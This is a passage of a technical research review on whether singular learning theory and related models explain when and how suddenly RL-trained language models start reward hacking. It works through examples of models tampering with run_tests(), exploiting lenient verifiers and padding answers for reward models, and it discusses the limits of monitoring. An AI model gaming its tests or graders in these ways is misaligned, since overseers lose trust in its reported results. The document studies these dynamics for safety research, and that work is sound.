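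All of this concerns a posterior, and n counts examples, not training steps. Cullen and colleagues warn against treating the two as the same. They study grokking, in which a network that has memorised a fixed data set suddenly begins to do well on new data. Chen and colleagues also say that a transition in the posterior need not have a counterpart in training. The switch from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest transition in their posterior, but they never saw it in their training runs. A posterior can shift its weight between distant regions however high the barrier between them, whereas training has to move along a path between them. Training also tends to linger near saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. As Levine points out, the definition of λ assumes a local minimum, and nobody has settled what should replace it at a saddle.

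### Does the theory apply to deep learning?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise (do well on examples they haven't seen). A large network can fit its training data in many ways, most of them useless on new data, yet training usually finds one that generalises. Some introductions to the theory had suggested that this happens because regions with low λ hold simple functions, and simple functions generalise. Skalse objected that the mathematics does not tie low λ to simple functions. The connection depends on how a model's parameters encode functions, and one can design an encoding that reverses it.

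Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 parameters. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. With one data point, λ is 1/2 for both x⁴ and the simpler curves through that point, although Skalse held that x⁴ has a lower λ. With data at five or more different inputs, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whatever its value, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial and only m differs.

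A simpler function can have a higher learning coefficient λ, as a model with one parameter shows. Let f(x) = (1 + θ³)x². At θ = 0 the model computes x², and the squared error around that point grows as θ⁶, so λ is 1/6. At θ = −1 the model outputs zero everywhere, which is simpler than x² by any ordinary standard, but the error around that point grows quadratically, so λ is 1/2.

Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the papers by Chen, Lau and Elliott and their colleagues, agreed in the comments on the post that such encodings exist. He said that λ measures how hard it is to pin down a solution within a given model, not how simple the function itself is. He also distinguished the question of how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, which the theory comes close to answering, from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise on real data, which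 it doesn't answer. Skalse agreed that the criticism was about exactly this second question.

In a comment quoted under Skalse's post, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam rejected the charge that the theory ignores the encoding. The coefficient λ depends on the data, the prior and the map from parameters to predictions, and a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data falls as λ/n. That is correct, but it does not answer most of Skalse's complaint, because the theory does not explain why λ should be low for real networks on real data.

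The two sides hardly disagree about phase transitions. Murfet sees them as the main use of the theory, ahead of generalisation, and Skalse thought it might well give a good account of them. The free energy formula only requires λ to measure volume, whatever kind of function the region holds. For reward hacking, though, Skalse's point is a useful warning against reading a low λ as a sign of good behaviour. Levine makes the related point that the theory does not imply that the solution with the most posterior weight does what its designers intended rather than taking a shortcut that looks the same on the training data.

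Skalse also objected that the theory describes the limit of infinite data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob develops this objection into what seems the more serious problem for measuring transitions. Watanabe's theorem holds the number of parameters fixed while the sample size n goes to infinity. Modern networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula becomes accurate only at sample sizes nobody will ever reach.

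A small change to the loss can also remove an exact singularity. Adding a tiny quadratic term to w⁴, to get w⁴ + 0.000001w², changes λ from 1/4 to 1/2. The new term dominates only when ε is below about 10⁻¹², which corresponds to about a trillion examples. With less data, the volume still behaves as if λ were 1/4. Vaintrob's own example is writing a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The theory makes a clear prediction when some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the others are well above zero. In real networks, the singular values fall gradually toward zero, and Vaintrob reports that the prediction then fails to capture even how the free energy grows with n.

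In reply to the original objection, Murfet said that only experiments can show how much data the formula needs, and that it had worked surprisingly well in the toy network with a few hundred examples. Murfet called it an open question whether the formula stays useful for larger models, with the amounts of data that language models are trained on. Results on other small systems are mixed. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) measured how λ grows with problem difficulty in polynomial models, linear networks and autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input). Some results matched known scaling laws, while others departed from the theory.

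The usual estimate of λ can be informative whether or not there is a singularity nearby, and Vaintrob does not dismiss it. It measures how much the loss rises when the parameters vary around a checkpoint, much as heat capacity measures how a material responds to warming. A jump in the estimate at the onset of exploitation would show that the loss landscape around the model had changed. Explaining the timing with the free energy formula would also require showing that the formula holds for that network at that amount of data.

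## What does the theory predict when a model switches to an exploit?

The free energy formula has a version for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss and attempts in place of examples. Elliott and colleagues published it in January 2026 and revised its main condition that November, after Edmund Lau found an error in the original. Their theorem can compare any two solutions under the same reward, including an intended solution and an exploit under the proxy reward, though it isn't specifically about reward hacking.

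### From examples to attempts

A trajectory, as Elliott and colleagues use the term, is the record of the situations the model met and the actions it took in one attempt. Each trajectory τ has a regret g(τ), the best expected total reward from its starting point minus the total the model earned.

The model produces its own data, and its policy changes during training, so most of the attempts come from older policies. To estimate how well a policy with parameters w would do, Elliott and colleagues give each old attempt an importance weight. This is the probability of the attempt under w divided by its probability under the policy that produced it:

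G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_{w_i}(τ_i)] g(τ_i).

Here w_i is the parameters that produced attempt τ_i, and q gives the probability of an attempt. If an old policy tampers with its tests in 1% of attempts and the new one would do so in 50%, each old attempt that tampers counts 50 times. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so only the two policies' action probabilities matter. The average of G_n(w) over possible data equals the regret G(w).

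The posterior has the same form as before, with G_n in place of the loss. Gradient descent on G_n would be a reweighted form of REINFORCE, a standard training algorithm, so the posterior and training at least share an objective. The theorem gives the free energy of a small region around a local minimum w₀ of the regret:

F ≈ nG_n(w₀) + λ log n,

with an error that is small compared with log n. Two solutions therefore trade places at a critical number of attempts n*, where n*/log n* is the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret.

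The formula for n* can predict which solution comes first, but not the training step at which the switch happens, because rewards have no natural unit. Under the reward rule of Deng and colleagues, a policy that solves 30% of problems has a proxy regret of 2.1 and one that always tampers has none. If λ is 5,300 higher for tampering, n* is about 25,600 attempts, or 100 training steps. Dividing every reward by ten would move n* to about step 1,250, but it would not change the actual training, which compares each attempt with others on the same problem and rescales the differences.

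The posterior can also favor an exploit that no attempt has used yet. For a policy that always tampers, G_n is zero even if no attempt so far has tampered, because attempts that didn't tamper have zero weight and any that did have zero regret. The same is true of a policy that always gives some useless answer that no attempt has given yet, until that answer appears in the data. In training, however, an update can only reinforce an exploit that the model has produced.

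### What the theorem requires

The main condition is that no reachable trajectory earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. A trajectory is reachable if some policy could produce it. The condition holds if the environment is deterministic and the model can express an optimal policy. Text generation is deterministic in this sense because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen symbol. Prompts can still be random because each has its own best expected return.

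A lottery shows why the condition matters. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The optimal policy plays safe and always gets exactly the optimal return. The January version required only this, so it allowed the lottery, but the November version rules it out. A winning gamble has a regret of −2. If the old policy gambled 1% of the time, a single win lowers nG_n by 200 for a policy that always gambles, so the posterior favours gambling over playing safe by a factor of e^200 until some losses come in.

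The theorem also requires the network to be an analytic function of its parameters. Smooth activation functions such as GeLU satisfy this, but ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not. Elliott and colleagues used ReLU in their own experiment. Most networks also can't express an exactly optimal policy, because their final layer gives every action some probability, however small. These gaps may not matter much in practice, but they mean the theorem doesn't strictly cover the networks people train.

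The formula needs another condition at a local minimum that is not global, such as an intended solution that an exploit outscores. Near that minimum, the importance-weighted regret of single attempts must not vary too much relative to the excess regret. The main condition guarantees this at a global minimum, but it has to be checked separately at any other local minimum. A version of the formula that uses the exact regret G instead of the estimate G_n holds at every local minimum without this extra condition.

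### Comparing an intended solution with an exploit

The table below is an inference from Elliott and colleagues' formula, since they don't sort exploits into cases themselves. It assumes that both solutions are local minima of the proxy regret and that the formula's two main terms determine which one is favored.

| Exploit compared with the intended solution | What the posterior favours as data grow | LLC when the model switches |
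|---|---|---|
| Lower proxy regret, higher LLC | The intended solution, then the exploit | Rises |
| Lower proxy regret, lower LLC | The exploit throughout | Falls, if training reaches the intended solution first |
| Higher proxy regret, lower LLC | The exploit, then the intended solution | Rises as the exploit disappears |
| Equal proxy regret | Whichever has the lower LLC | Falls, if training moves to the simpler one |

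An exploit with both higher regret and a higher LLC never wins.

In EleutherAI's coding problems, which have 26 partial exploits, hacking may have lower regret and a higher LLC. A policy that hacks every problem has to recognise which exploit works on which problem, and this may take more precisely set parameters than solving the easy problems and failing the rest. If so, the theory predicts a delayed switch to hacking, with a rise in the LLC. But Elliott and colleagues predict the same pattern for ordinary progress in reinforcement learning, and they observed it in their gridworld. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) points to a similar difficulty in statistical learning generally, where the posterior's jumps between regions as data grow make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

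The run_tests() loophole looks more like an exploit with lower regret and a lower LLC, because the same few lines of code pass on every problem, whereas an honest policy needs a different program for each. If the tampering policy has the lower LLC, the posterior favours it from the start, so there is no Bayesian phase transition. Training could still produce a long delay and a sudden onset, but the delay would come from the search for a working hack. The LLC should then fall at the switch, and an alarm triggered only by rises would miss it.

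The prior could still produce a transition in this case. Training a language model starts from a pretrained network, so a natural prior would strongly favour parameters near that network. If the honest region is much closer to it than the exploit is, the posterior can favour the honest region at first and then shift to the exploit as data accumulate. This would be a Bayesian transition with a falling LLC, but its timing would depend on the prior, which the formula's two main terms do not include.

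An exploit with higher regret and a lower LLC than the intended solution would appear early and then give way to it. For example, if a grader gives some credit to any long answer and more to a good one, a model could first learn to pad its answers and later learn to answer well. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) makes the same point about learning programs from examples. At small to moderate sample sizes, a program that is wrong but fits well on average can dominate a correct one if its learning coefficient is low enough. Such an exploit goes away with more training, so the sudden change would be an improvement.

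The intended solution and the exploit have equal regret when both earn full marks, as with a model that solves every problem and one that always tampers. Elliott and colleagues discuss a similar tie in their gridworld, where a policy that goes to the top-left corner does as well as one that goes to the cheese if the cheese is always in that corner. Earlier work found that agents trained this way learn to go to the corner. *Patterning* (2026) suggests using such ties by changing the training data so that the unwanted solution's LLC rises while the wanted one's stays the same. For tampering, that might mean adding problems on which the usual hack needs many special cases.

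A switch to a simpler solution with the same loss is hard to explain. If the two solutions have equal loss and the simpler one has lower complexity, it has the lower free energy to leading order, and the posterior should never have favoured the other one. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* allows for such switches, but they depend on smaller terms in the free energy. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the estimated LLC falling during some periods of training, and they call a full theory of these periods an open problem.

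Reasoning of this kind has had some success outside reinforcement learning. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a linear rule from a few examples and apply it to a new input. Each rule came from a fixed set of M rules. A network could memorise the set, which gives the lowest loss, or learn a general method that works for any rule. Carroll and colleagues argued that when the set is small, memorising it should have both a lower loss and a lower LLC than the general method, and with few rules the networks went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first moved towards the general method and then turned to memorising. As the theory predicts, the estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with M and passed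 that of the general method at about the value of M where networks began moving towards the general method first.

The theory did less well with 362 rules or more. The formula implies that a network must eventually switch to the more accurate solution, but these networks never left the general method. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little training and a real difference between gradient training and Bayesian learning. For reward hacking, this means a model may never switch to an exploit even if the formula predicts that it eventually will.

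### Noisy graders

Suppose a grader gives a perfect solution one point nine times out of ten, at random, and nothing else does better. The best expected return is 0.9, but a lucky pass earns 1. Whether that breaks the theorem's condition depends on how one describes the task. Elliott and colleagues calculate an attempt's return from the expected reward of each action, so luck that affects only the score averages out and doesn't break the condition. If the model sees the verdict and can try again, the verdict is part of the environment's state, and a lucky pass breaks the condition. In either case, actual training uses the scores the grader gave.

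Noise matters most when two solutions have the same regret. If one of them gets a noisy score, the difference between their summed scores has a random part that grows as √n, while the complexity term grows only as log n. With the grader above, and ignoring the importance weights, the random part is typically about 30 after 10,000 attempts. This is as large as the effect of a difference of 3 in λ, and the equivalent difference rises to about 22 after a million attempts. So a difference in LLC might not break the tie.

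A reliable exploit can restore the condition. If tampering earns the full point every time, the best expected return is 1, and no attempt can beat it. The honest solution then has a regret of 0.1 because the grader sometimes rejects correct work, whereas with a noiseless grader it would tie with the exploit.

### Is the intended solution a minimum at all?

A more basic problem is that the intended solution may not be a local minimum of the proxy regret. Lau and colleagues and *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) both assume a local minimum when defining the LLC, and Elliott and colleagues assume one in their theorem.

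Tampering earns 3.5 points, and the honest policy that solves 30% of problems averages 1.4. A policy that tampers with probability p and otherwise behaves like that honest policy therefore has a proxy regret of 2.1(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises. If the network can raise p slightly without changing anything else, the honest policy is not a local minimum of the regret, so it has no LLC and the table above doesn't apply.

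The slope can look like a plateau. Networks usually control p through its log-odds, and the regret falls by 2.1p(1 − p) per unit of log-odds. This rate is 0.0021 at p = 0.1% and 0.525 at p = 50%, a 250-fold increase. The regret could therefore stay nearly flat for a long time and then drop quickly without the run leaving a minimum.

The intended solution can still be a minimum. If it earns full marks on every problem, no exploit can outscore it. It can also be a minimum when the exploit takes several steps and a failed attempt loses reward. Suppose tampering takes two steps, and a model that fails the second gets only the half point for code that compiles. If the model completes the second step with probability r, starting to tamper earns 0.5 + 3r on average, which beats the honest 1.4 only when r is above 0.3. A model that is bad at the second step therefore loses reward by taking the first.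 As long as the model never takes the first step, r can change without affecting the regret, so the minimum has a flat direction. If r drifts above 0.3, starting to tamper earns more than the intended solution.

So the formula may suit complicated exploits better than simple ones. For a one-step exploit on problems that the model often fails, the idea of two competing valleys is probably wrong. The objection may even apply to the plateaus in Elliott and colleagues' gridworld. Their agent starts in a random cell, so any suboptimal policy could improve by changing its move somewhere. These plateaus are true minima only if the network can't make such a change without doing worse elsewhere.

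Researchers can still calculate the usual LLC estimate at a point that isn't a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues did so throughout training and obtained stable values by keeping the sampler close to the checkpoint. These values describe the local landscape, but they need not equal the λ in the free energy formula. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures the volume of nearby parameters that behave almost like the current model. The current model always minimizes this difference in behaviour, because its difference from itself is zero. But the volume doesn't depend on reward, so it can't show which of two solutions the posterior would favour.

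### Does simplicity lead to misalignment?

Elliott and colleagues use their theorem to argue that reinforcement learning may produce misaligned models. Suppose the optimal policy is safe, and call a policy misaligned if its regret exceeds the optimum by more than an allowed gap. After n attempts, the posterior can still favour a misaligned policy if its λ is lower than the optimal policy's by more than the gap times n/log n. With a gap of 0.01, λ has to be lower by about 87 after 100,000 attempts and about 724 after a million, so more training makes this kind of misalignment harder to sustain.

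They think goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one only in some situations, is a likely example. Partway through training, their agent heads for the corner and collects the cheese only if it is on the way. If training stopped there, the agent would have the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

The argument works less well for reward hacking because it assumes that the policy with the lowest regret is safe. Under a flawed proxy, that policy may be an exploit. The same inequality then implies that simplicity can favor an intended solution for a while, but that more training removes this advantage. The argument covers only the comparison in the table where the unwanted policy is simpler and scores worse.

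Elliott and colleagues give a separate argument about reward hacking that starts from the reward model rather than the policy. A reward model trained on human preferences might learn that longer answers are better, because this rule is simpler than judging quality and fits the data about as well. The free energy formula for supervised learning implies that the posterior would favour the simpler rule. Training a policy on that reward model would then amplify the bias. This argument may explain the flaws in proxy rewards, but it doesn't predict when a policy will start to exploit them.

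The only proved part of this reasoning is that, under the stated conditions, a posterior can favour a simpler solution with higher regret. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that treating the number of training attempts as n is an analogy. It is a plausible guess that length is a simpler rule than quality, in the sense of having a lower λ, and that policy training amplifies it through its own simplicity bias.

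## What else could make the onset look sudden?

A policy can switch to an exploit quickly even when the loss landscape is a single slope with no competing valleys. Each time an exploit earns reward, training makes it more likely, so the policy uses it and is rewarded for it more often. This feedback can produce a long period with few exploits followed by a steep rise. The way researchers count exploits can make the rise look steeper, or create an apparent jump when the model is changing gradually.

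### A policy with two behaviours

Suppose that on every attempt a policy either exploits the grader, with probability p, or works honestly. The exploit earns D more reward. A single parameter θ, the log-odds of exploiting, controls the choice. Expected reward is then the honest reward plus Dp, and its slope with respect to θ is Dp(1 − p). Plain gradient ascent moves θ in proportion to that slope. With k for the learning rate times D,

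dθ/dt = k p(1 − p), and so dp/dt = k p²(1 − p)².

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once in the exploit's contribution to the gradient and once in how much p changes for a small change in θ. Both are therefore small while p is close to zero.

If p starts at 0.001 and k is 0.1 per step, exploits take about 10,100 steps to reach half of all attempts. They stay below 10% for the first 10,000 steps, then go from 10% to 90% in about 270, which is 2.6% of the time taken to reach half. In the earlier example of a Bayesian phase transition, with a critical sample size of about 19,800, the corresponding figure was 2.5%. The two changes are about equally sharp, but the regret here is D(1 − p), which keeps falling as θ rises, so it has no second minimum, and complexity plays no part in the change.

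Other update rules give a different curve. Natural-gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour, which cancels one factor of p(1 − p):

dθ/dt = k, and so dp/dt = k p(1 − p).

This is the replicator equation from biology, in which a type spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. With the same numbers, exploits reach 50% after 69 steps and go from 10% to 90% in 44 steps. The rise now takes 64% as long as the time to reach 50%, so it looks much less like a jump.

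The starting probability also matters more under the plain-gradient rule than under the replicator rule. Making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the plain-gradient wait by about ten, but adds only 23 steps to the replicator wait. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, uses "rich-get-richer" for dynamics in which the starting point has this kind of influence.

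Prime Intellect's bonus words allow a rough comparison. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of stories before training and "forgotten" in 7.81%. "Copper" should take about 20 times as long as "forgotten" to reach half of the stories under the plain gradient, and about 2.3 times as long under the replicator equation. It took 45 steps against 11, or 4.1 times as long, which is closer to the replicator equation's prediction. The comparison is weak because the starting rate for "copper" probably comes from only two stories. Adam, a common training algorithm, could explain the result because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. With little noise, this would move θ at a nearly constant speed, as in the replicator equation.

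### A rare exploit has to turn up first

These equations describe average updates, but training can only reinforce an exploit that appears in an attempt. With 256 attempts per step, as in the LeetCode runs, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears about every four steps. At 1 in 100,000, the average wait is about 390 steps, but one run in ten would find the exploit within 41 steps and one in ten would still not have found it after 900. Repeated runs of the same recipe could therefore start hacking at very different times on the same landscape.

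Near misses don't necessarily help a policy learn. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses a policy that learns to steer a point to a target. In the simplest case, the part of the update that comes from reward is proportional to the remaining distance times the probability of a hit, which falls along a bell curve as the distance grows. A policy whose average endpoint is four standard deviations from the target therefore moves towards it about 450 times more slowly than one whose average endpoint is one standard deviation away. Progress is very slow at first and then fast, even though the target never moves and the policy changes continuously.

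When a rare exploit appears, comparing attempts within a group amplifies its effect on training. Suppose m of 16 attempts at a problem are exploits, all exploits earn the same score, and all honest attempts earn the same lower score. Each exploit's advantage, its distance above the group's average in standard deviations, is √((16 − m)/m). The advantage is 3.9 for a lone exploit, 1 when half the attempts are exploits, and 0.26 when 15 of them are. While exploits are rare, the average update to θ is about 3.9 times what the plain gradient gives with D = 1.

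The size of D cancels out of this calculation. If nothing else makes the scores in a group vary, normalisation gives an exploit that adds a hundredth of a point the same training signal as one that adds three points, so even a trivial flaw in the grader can produce a strong signal.

The table compares the three rules for an exploit that starts at 0.1%, with a learning rate of 0.1 and D = 1. The figures for groups of 16 come from numerically integrating the average update.

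| Update rule | Steps until half of attempts are exploits | Steps from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10,100 | 270 | 2.6% |
| Normalised in groups of 16 | 2,700 | 115 | 4% |
| Replicator | 69 | 44 | 64% |

A language model shares its parameters across many problems, so the number of steps should not be taken literally, and the shapes of the curves are more informative. Prime Intellect's 20-step climb was slow compared with the wait before it. This fits the replicator curve quite well, and explaining it doesn't require a phase transition.

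### When correct answers earn just as much

A real policy can also fail, and its correct answers may earn as much as its hacks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin work out when hacks gain ground in this setting. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a set of tests, accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. Under exact gradient ascent, q grows whenever

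(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected answers fastest. The left term, "leakage", is positive when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. The other term, "hack bias", is never negative. If the directions stay the same, it grows with q because hacks make up more of what training reinforces.

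Moya and colleagues also solve a case with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so hacks gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted ones. Runs that start just below and just above that threshold would move in opposite directions. This is a tipping point, but no valley separates the outcomes, since every mixture of only the correct answer and the hack has zero regret. The replicator equation has no such threshold, because two behaviours with equal reward grow at the same rate and their ratio stays constant.

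Under both rules, a hack that starts out rarer than the correct answer can't overtake it on a single problem without an advantage from elsewhere. That advantage most likely comes from problems the model can't solve, where training reinforces the hack without competition from correct answers. If the model then applies the hack to problems it can solve, hacking may spread quickly after a long period in which training seemed to favor correct answers. This would explain why the coding models in *From Rebound to Remedy* returned to hacking when correct solutions were scarce.

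A growing share of hacks lowers correctness only when the shift towards hacks removes more correct answers than the rise in acceptance adds. Moya and colleagues showed this in simulated one-step decision problems. When hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness and reward both improved. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning. At 30%, it first rose and then fell, even though the task, the check and the algorithm stayed the same.

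They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed. Hacks became dominant within 20 rounds. This is good evidence that training amplifies hacks but weak evidence about sudden onset, because the model didn't have to discover the hack. The researchers had first fine-tuned it on a mixture with as many hacks as correct answers (30% each), so hacks already made up roughly half of its accepted answers before reinforcement learning began.

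### Exploits that work everywhere

Amplification also depends on how many tasks reward the same behaviour. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. If the measured pressures account for a steep rise in hacking, a phase transition would add little to the explanation of its timing, though the loss landscape could still influence how strong those pressures are.

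*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reasoning about reward can start very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability against task diversity.

The plain-gradient model above also produces a line of this kind. Suppose training rotates through N environments. A general exploit with starting probability a is reinforced at every step, so its wait is roughly 1/(ka). A solution that works in only one environment, with starting probability b, is reinforced at one step in N, so its wait is roughly N/(kb). The general exploit takes over first if a is greater than b/N. If b is 1% and N is 100, this is true of any exploit with a starting probability above 1 in 10,000. Moving from 90 environments to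 110 could then change which behaviour takes over first. Across a series of runs, that change might look like a phase transition, even though both behaviours grow smoothly.

### Jumps that come from the measurement

A pass-or-fail measure can make steady change look sudden. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training tasks with about 22 criteria each, in which an answer earns reward only if it meets all of them. Suppose the model meets each criterion independently with the same probability. If that probability is 80%, only 0.7% of answers pass. The pass rate rises to 10% at 90% per criterion, 32% at 95%, and 80% at 99%. A plot of the pass rate alone would stay almost flat and then climb steeply.

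*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) popularized the argument that the choice of measure can make gradual improvement look sudden. Other researchers had reported that larger language models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many of these jumps become gradual under a measure that gives partial credit, such as counting the wrong digits in an arithmetic answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, even with continuous measures, performance stays at chance until a model's training loss falls below a threshold.

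Exploitation can also build up from many small habits, such as longer answers, more confident wording and more flattery. Suppose a judge flags an answer as an exploit when the combined effect of these habits passes a threshold, which at first lies four standard deviations above the average answer. If the average drifts up at a constant speed and reaches the threshold at step 200, the share of flagged answers rises from 10% at step 136 to 90% at step 264. If answers vary only a quarter as much, the same drift produces that rise in 32 steps instead of 128. The model changes no faster at the onset than before it in either case.

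The sampling method can also make the onset look sudden. Evaluators sometimes take only the model's most probable answer to each prompt. In the two-behaviour policy, that answer is honest at p = 0.49 and an exploit at p = 0.51, so the measured share of exploits jumps from zero to 100% while the policy barely changes. Random sampling avoids this because the share of exploits among the sampled attempts estimates p directly. The coding experiments counted overwritten test functions among randomly sampled attempts, so this kind of artefact is unlikely to explain their steep rises.

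A threshold inside the reward is different because it changes the training itself. In *RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a very simple network that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. In one version, it earns reward only if all 12 decisions are right. A network that guesses succeeds once in 4,096 tries, so it rarely gets anything to learn from. They derived exact equations for the average course of learning in the limit of many inputs, and simulations with 900 inputs agreed well. Learning under such sparse rewards starts late. Giving partial credit only when plotting the results would smooth the curve but would not remove the delay.

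Some collapses are hard to attribute to the measurement scale. Reflection AI tracked its model's conversational quality with Elo scores, which convert win rates into a form of log-odds and so remove the S-shape of a replicator curve. Under the company's first training recipe, the score peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model.

### A corner in the set of policies

True reward can also turn downwards abruptly without any jump in the policy. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and both true reward and the proxy are linear functions on it. A policy that follows the steepest increase in the proxy moves in a straight line until it hits a face, where it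 has to turn. True reward may rise along with the proxy before the turn, then fall as the proxy keeps rising in the new direction.

A policy that chooses among three kinds of answer is enough to show the effect. Failed answers have a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. Careful answers have a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 3, while showy answers have a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 2. The policy starts by choosing each kind with probability 1/3.

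| Point on the path | Failed | Careful | Showy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Corner | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 2 |

Before the corner, the policy raises its proxy reward by producing fewer failed answers. Once none are left, it can only raise it further by replacing careful answers with showy ones. True reward therefore peaks sharply, even though the share of showy answers never jumps and grows more slowly after the corner. A neural network would probably smooth the corner, because gradient steps on its parameters don't follow straight lines through the set of policies.

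This geometry has little to do with singular learning theory, because it describes the set of possible behaviours, while the learning coefficient depends on how parameters map to behaviour. The proxy is linear on a convex solid, so it has no separate local optima in this picture.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Some obvious tests don't distinguish a phase transition from the effect of the plain gradient. Doubling the exploit's reward advantage halves the wait under the plain gradient, and doubling the regret gap in the earlier Bayesian example also makes the switch happen sooner, after about 9,100 examples instead of about 19,800.

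A better test is to change how common the exploit is at the start. Under amplification, the onset depends heavily on this starting frequency, which doesn't appear in the two main terms of the free energy formula. The evidence so far favours amplification. Most of Khalifa and colleagues' models that hadn't learned to hack did so soon after fine-tuning on data containing a few hacks. This isn't decisive, because fine-tuning also moves the model to a different part of the landscape, and a model has to find an exploit before it can make any kind of switch to it.

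Moya and colleagues prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that some questions cannot be answered from the training record. If a check would accept the same answers whether all of them are correct or some are hacks, training proceeds identically in both cases, so no monitor can distinguish them from the answers, scores, parameters and gradients alone. The same limit applies to LLC estimates for the proxy regret, which use only such information. Labels from people or a better check would supply the missing information. In the digit experiment, correcting the training with labels for a quarter of the accepted answers raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%.

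The table below lists the predictions of the models above. The explanations can combine, for example if a model finds a separate valley by chance and training then amplifies its use.

| Observation | Amplification | Artefact of the measure | Geometric transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers rescore the same checkpoints with a graded measure and random sampling | The rise stays steep | The rise becomes gradual | The rise stays steep |
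| They log the speed at which the log-odds of exploiting change | The current share of exploits largely determines the speed | The speed doesn't change at the apparent onset | The speed changes abruptly when the model leaves its old region |
| They make the exploit ten times as common before training | Onset comes earlier, by a large factor under the plain gradient | Onset moves only as far as the underlying quantity has moved | The posterior's switch point stays put, unless the change alters the prior or the regions |
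| They restart from checkpoints just before the rise with new random seeds | Onset dates agree closely once every batch contains exploits | Onset dates agree closely | Onset dates may scatter right up to the jump, if noise has to carry the model over a barrier |
| They estimate the LLC before and after, with one fixed regret function | Before the rise, longer sampling tends to find lower regret nearby, so the estimate drifts down | The estimate shows no break at the apparent onset | The estimate settles at one value before and another after. It rises in the usual case that Elliott and colleagues describe, and may fall for a simple exploit |

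## How is the learning coefficient estimated, and how far can it be trusted?

The standard method for estimating the LLC, from Lau and colleagues, starts from a saved checkpoint, moves the parameters around at random nearby, and measures how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means that many nearby settings work almost as well, so the solution is degenerate. Anyone with the checkpoint and some data can do this. It is much less certain that the result equals the learning coefficient λ, or even changes when λ does.

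### From a checkpoint to a number

The method relies on the volume law, ε^λ. If we draw nearby parameters with probability proportional to exp(−t × excess loss), their average excess loss under this law is λ/t, so multiplying that average by t gives λ. A larger t keeps the draws closer to the minimum. Researchers usually write t as nβ, where n is the number of examples and β is an inverse temperature. Watanabe's theory suggests β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples.

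Exact draws are impractical for a large network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. The procedure has four steps.

1. Start at the checkpoint w* and record its loss.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L on a random batch of examples, and change the parameters by Δw = (η/2)[γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L(w)] + √η z. Here η is the step size, z is fresh random noise, and γ sets the strength of a pull back to the checkpoint.
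3. Repeat this thousands of times, recording the batch loss at each step, and discard the early part of the run.
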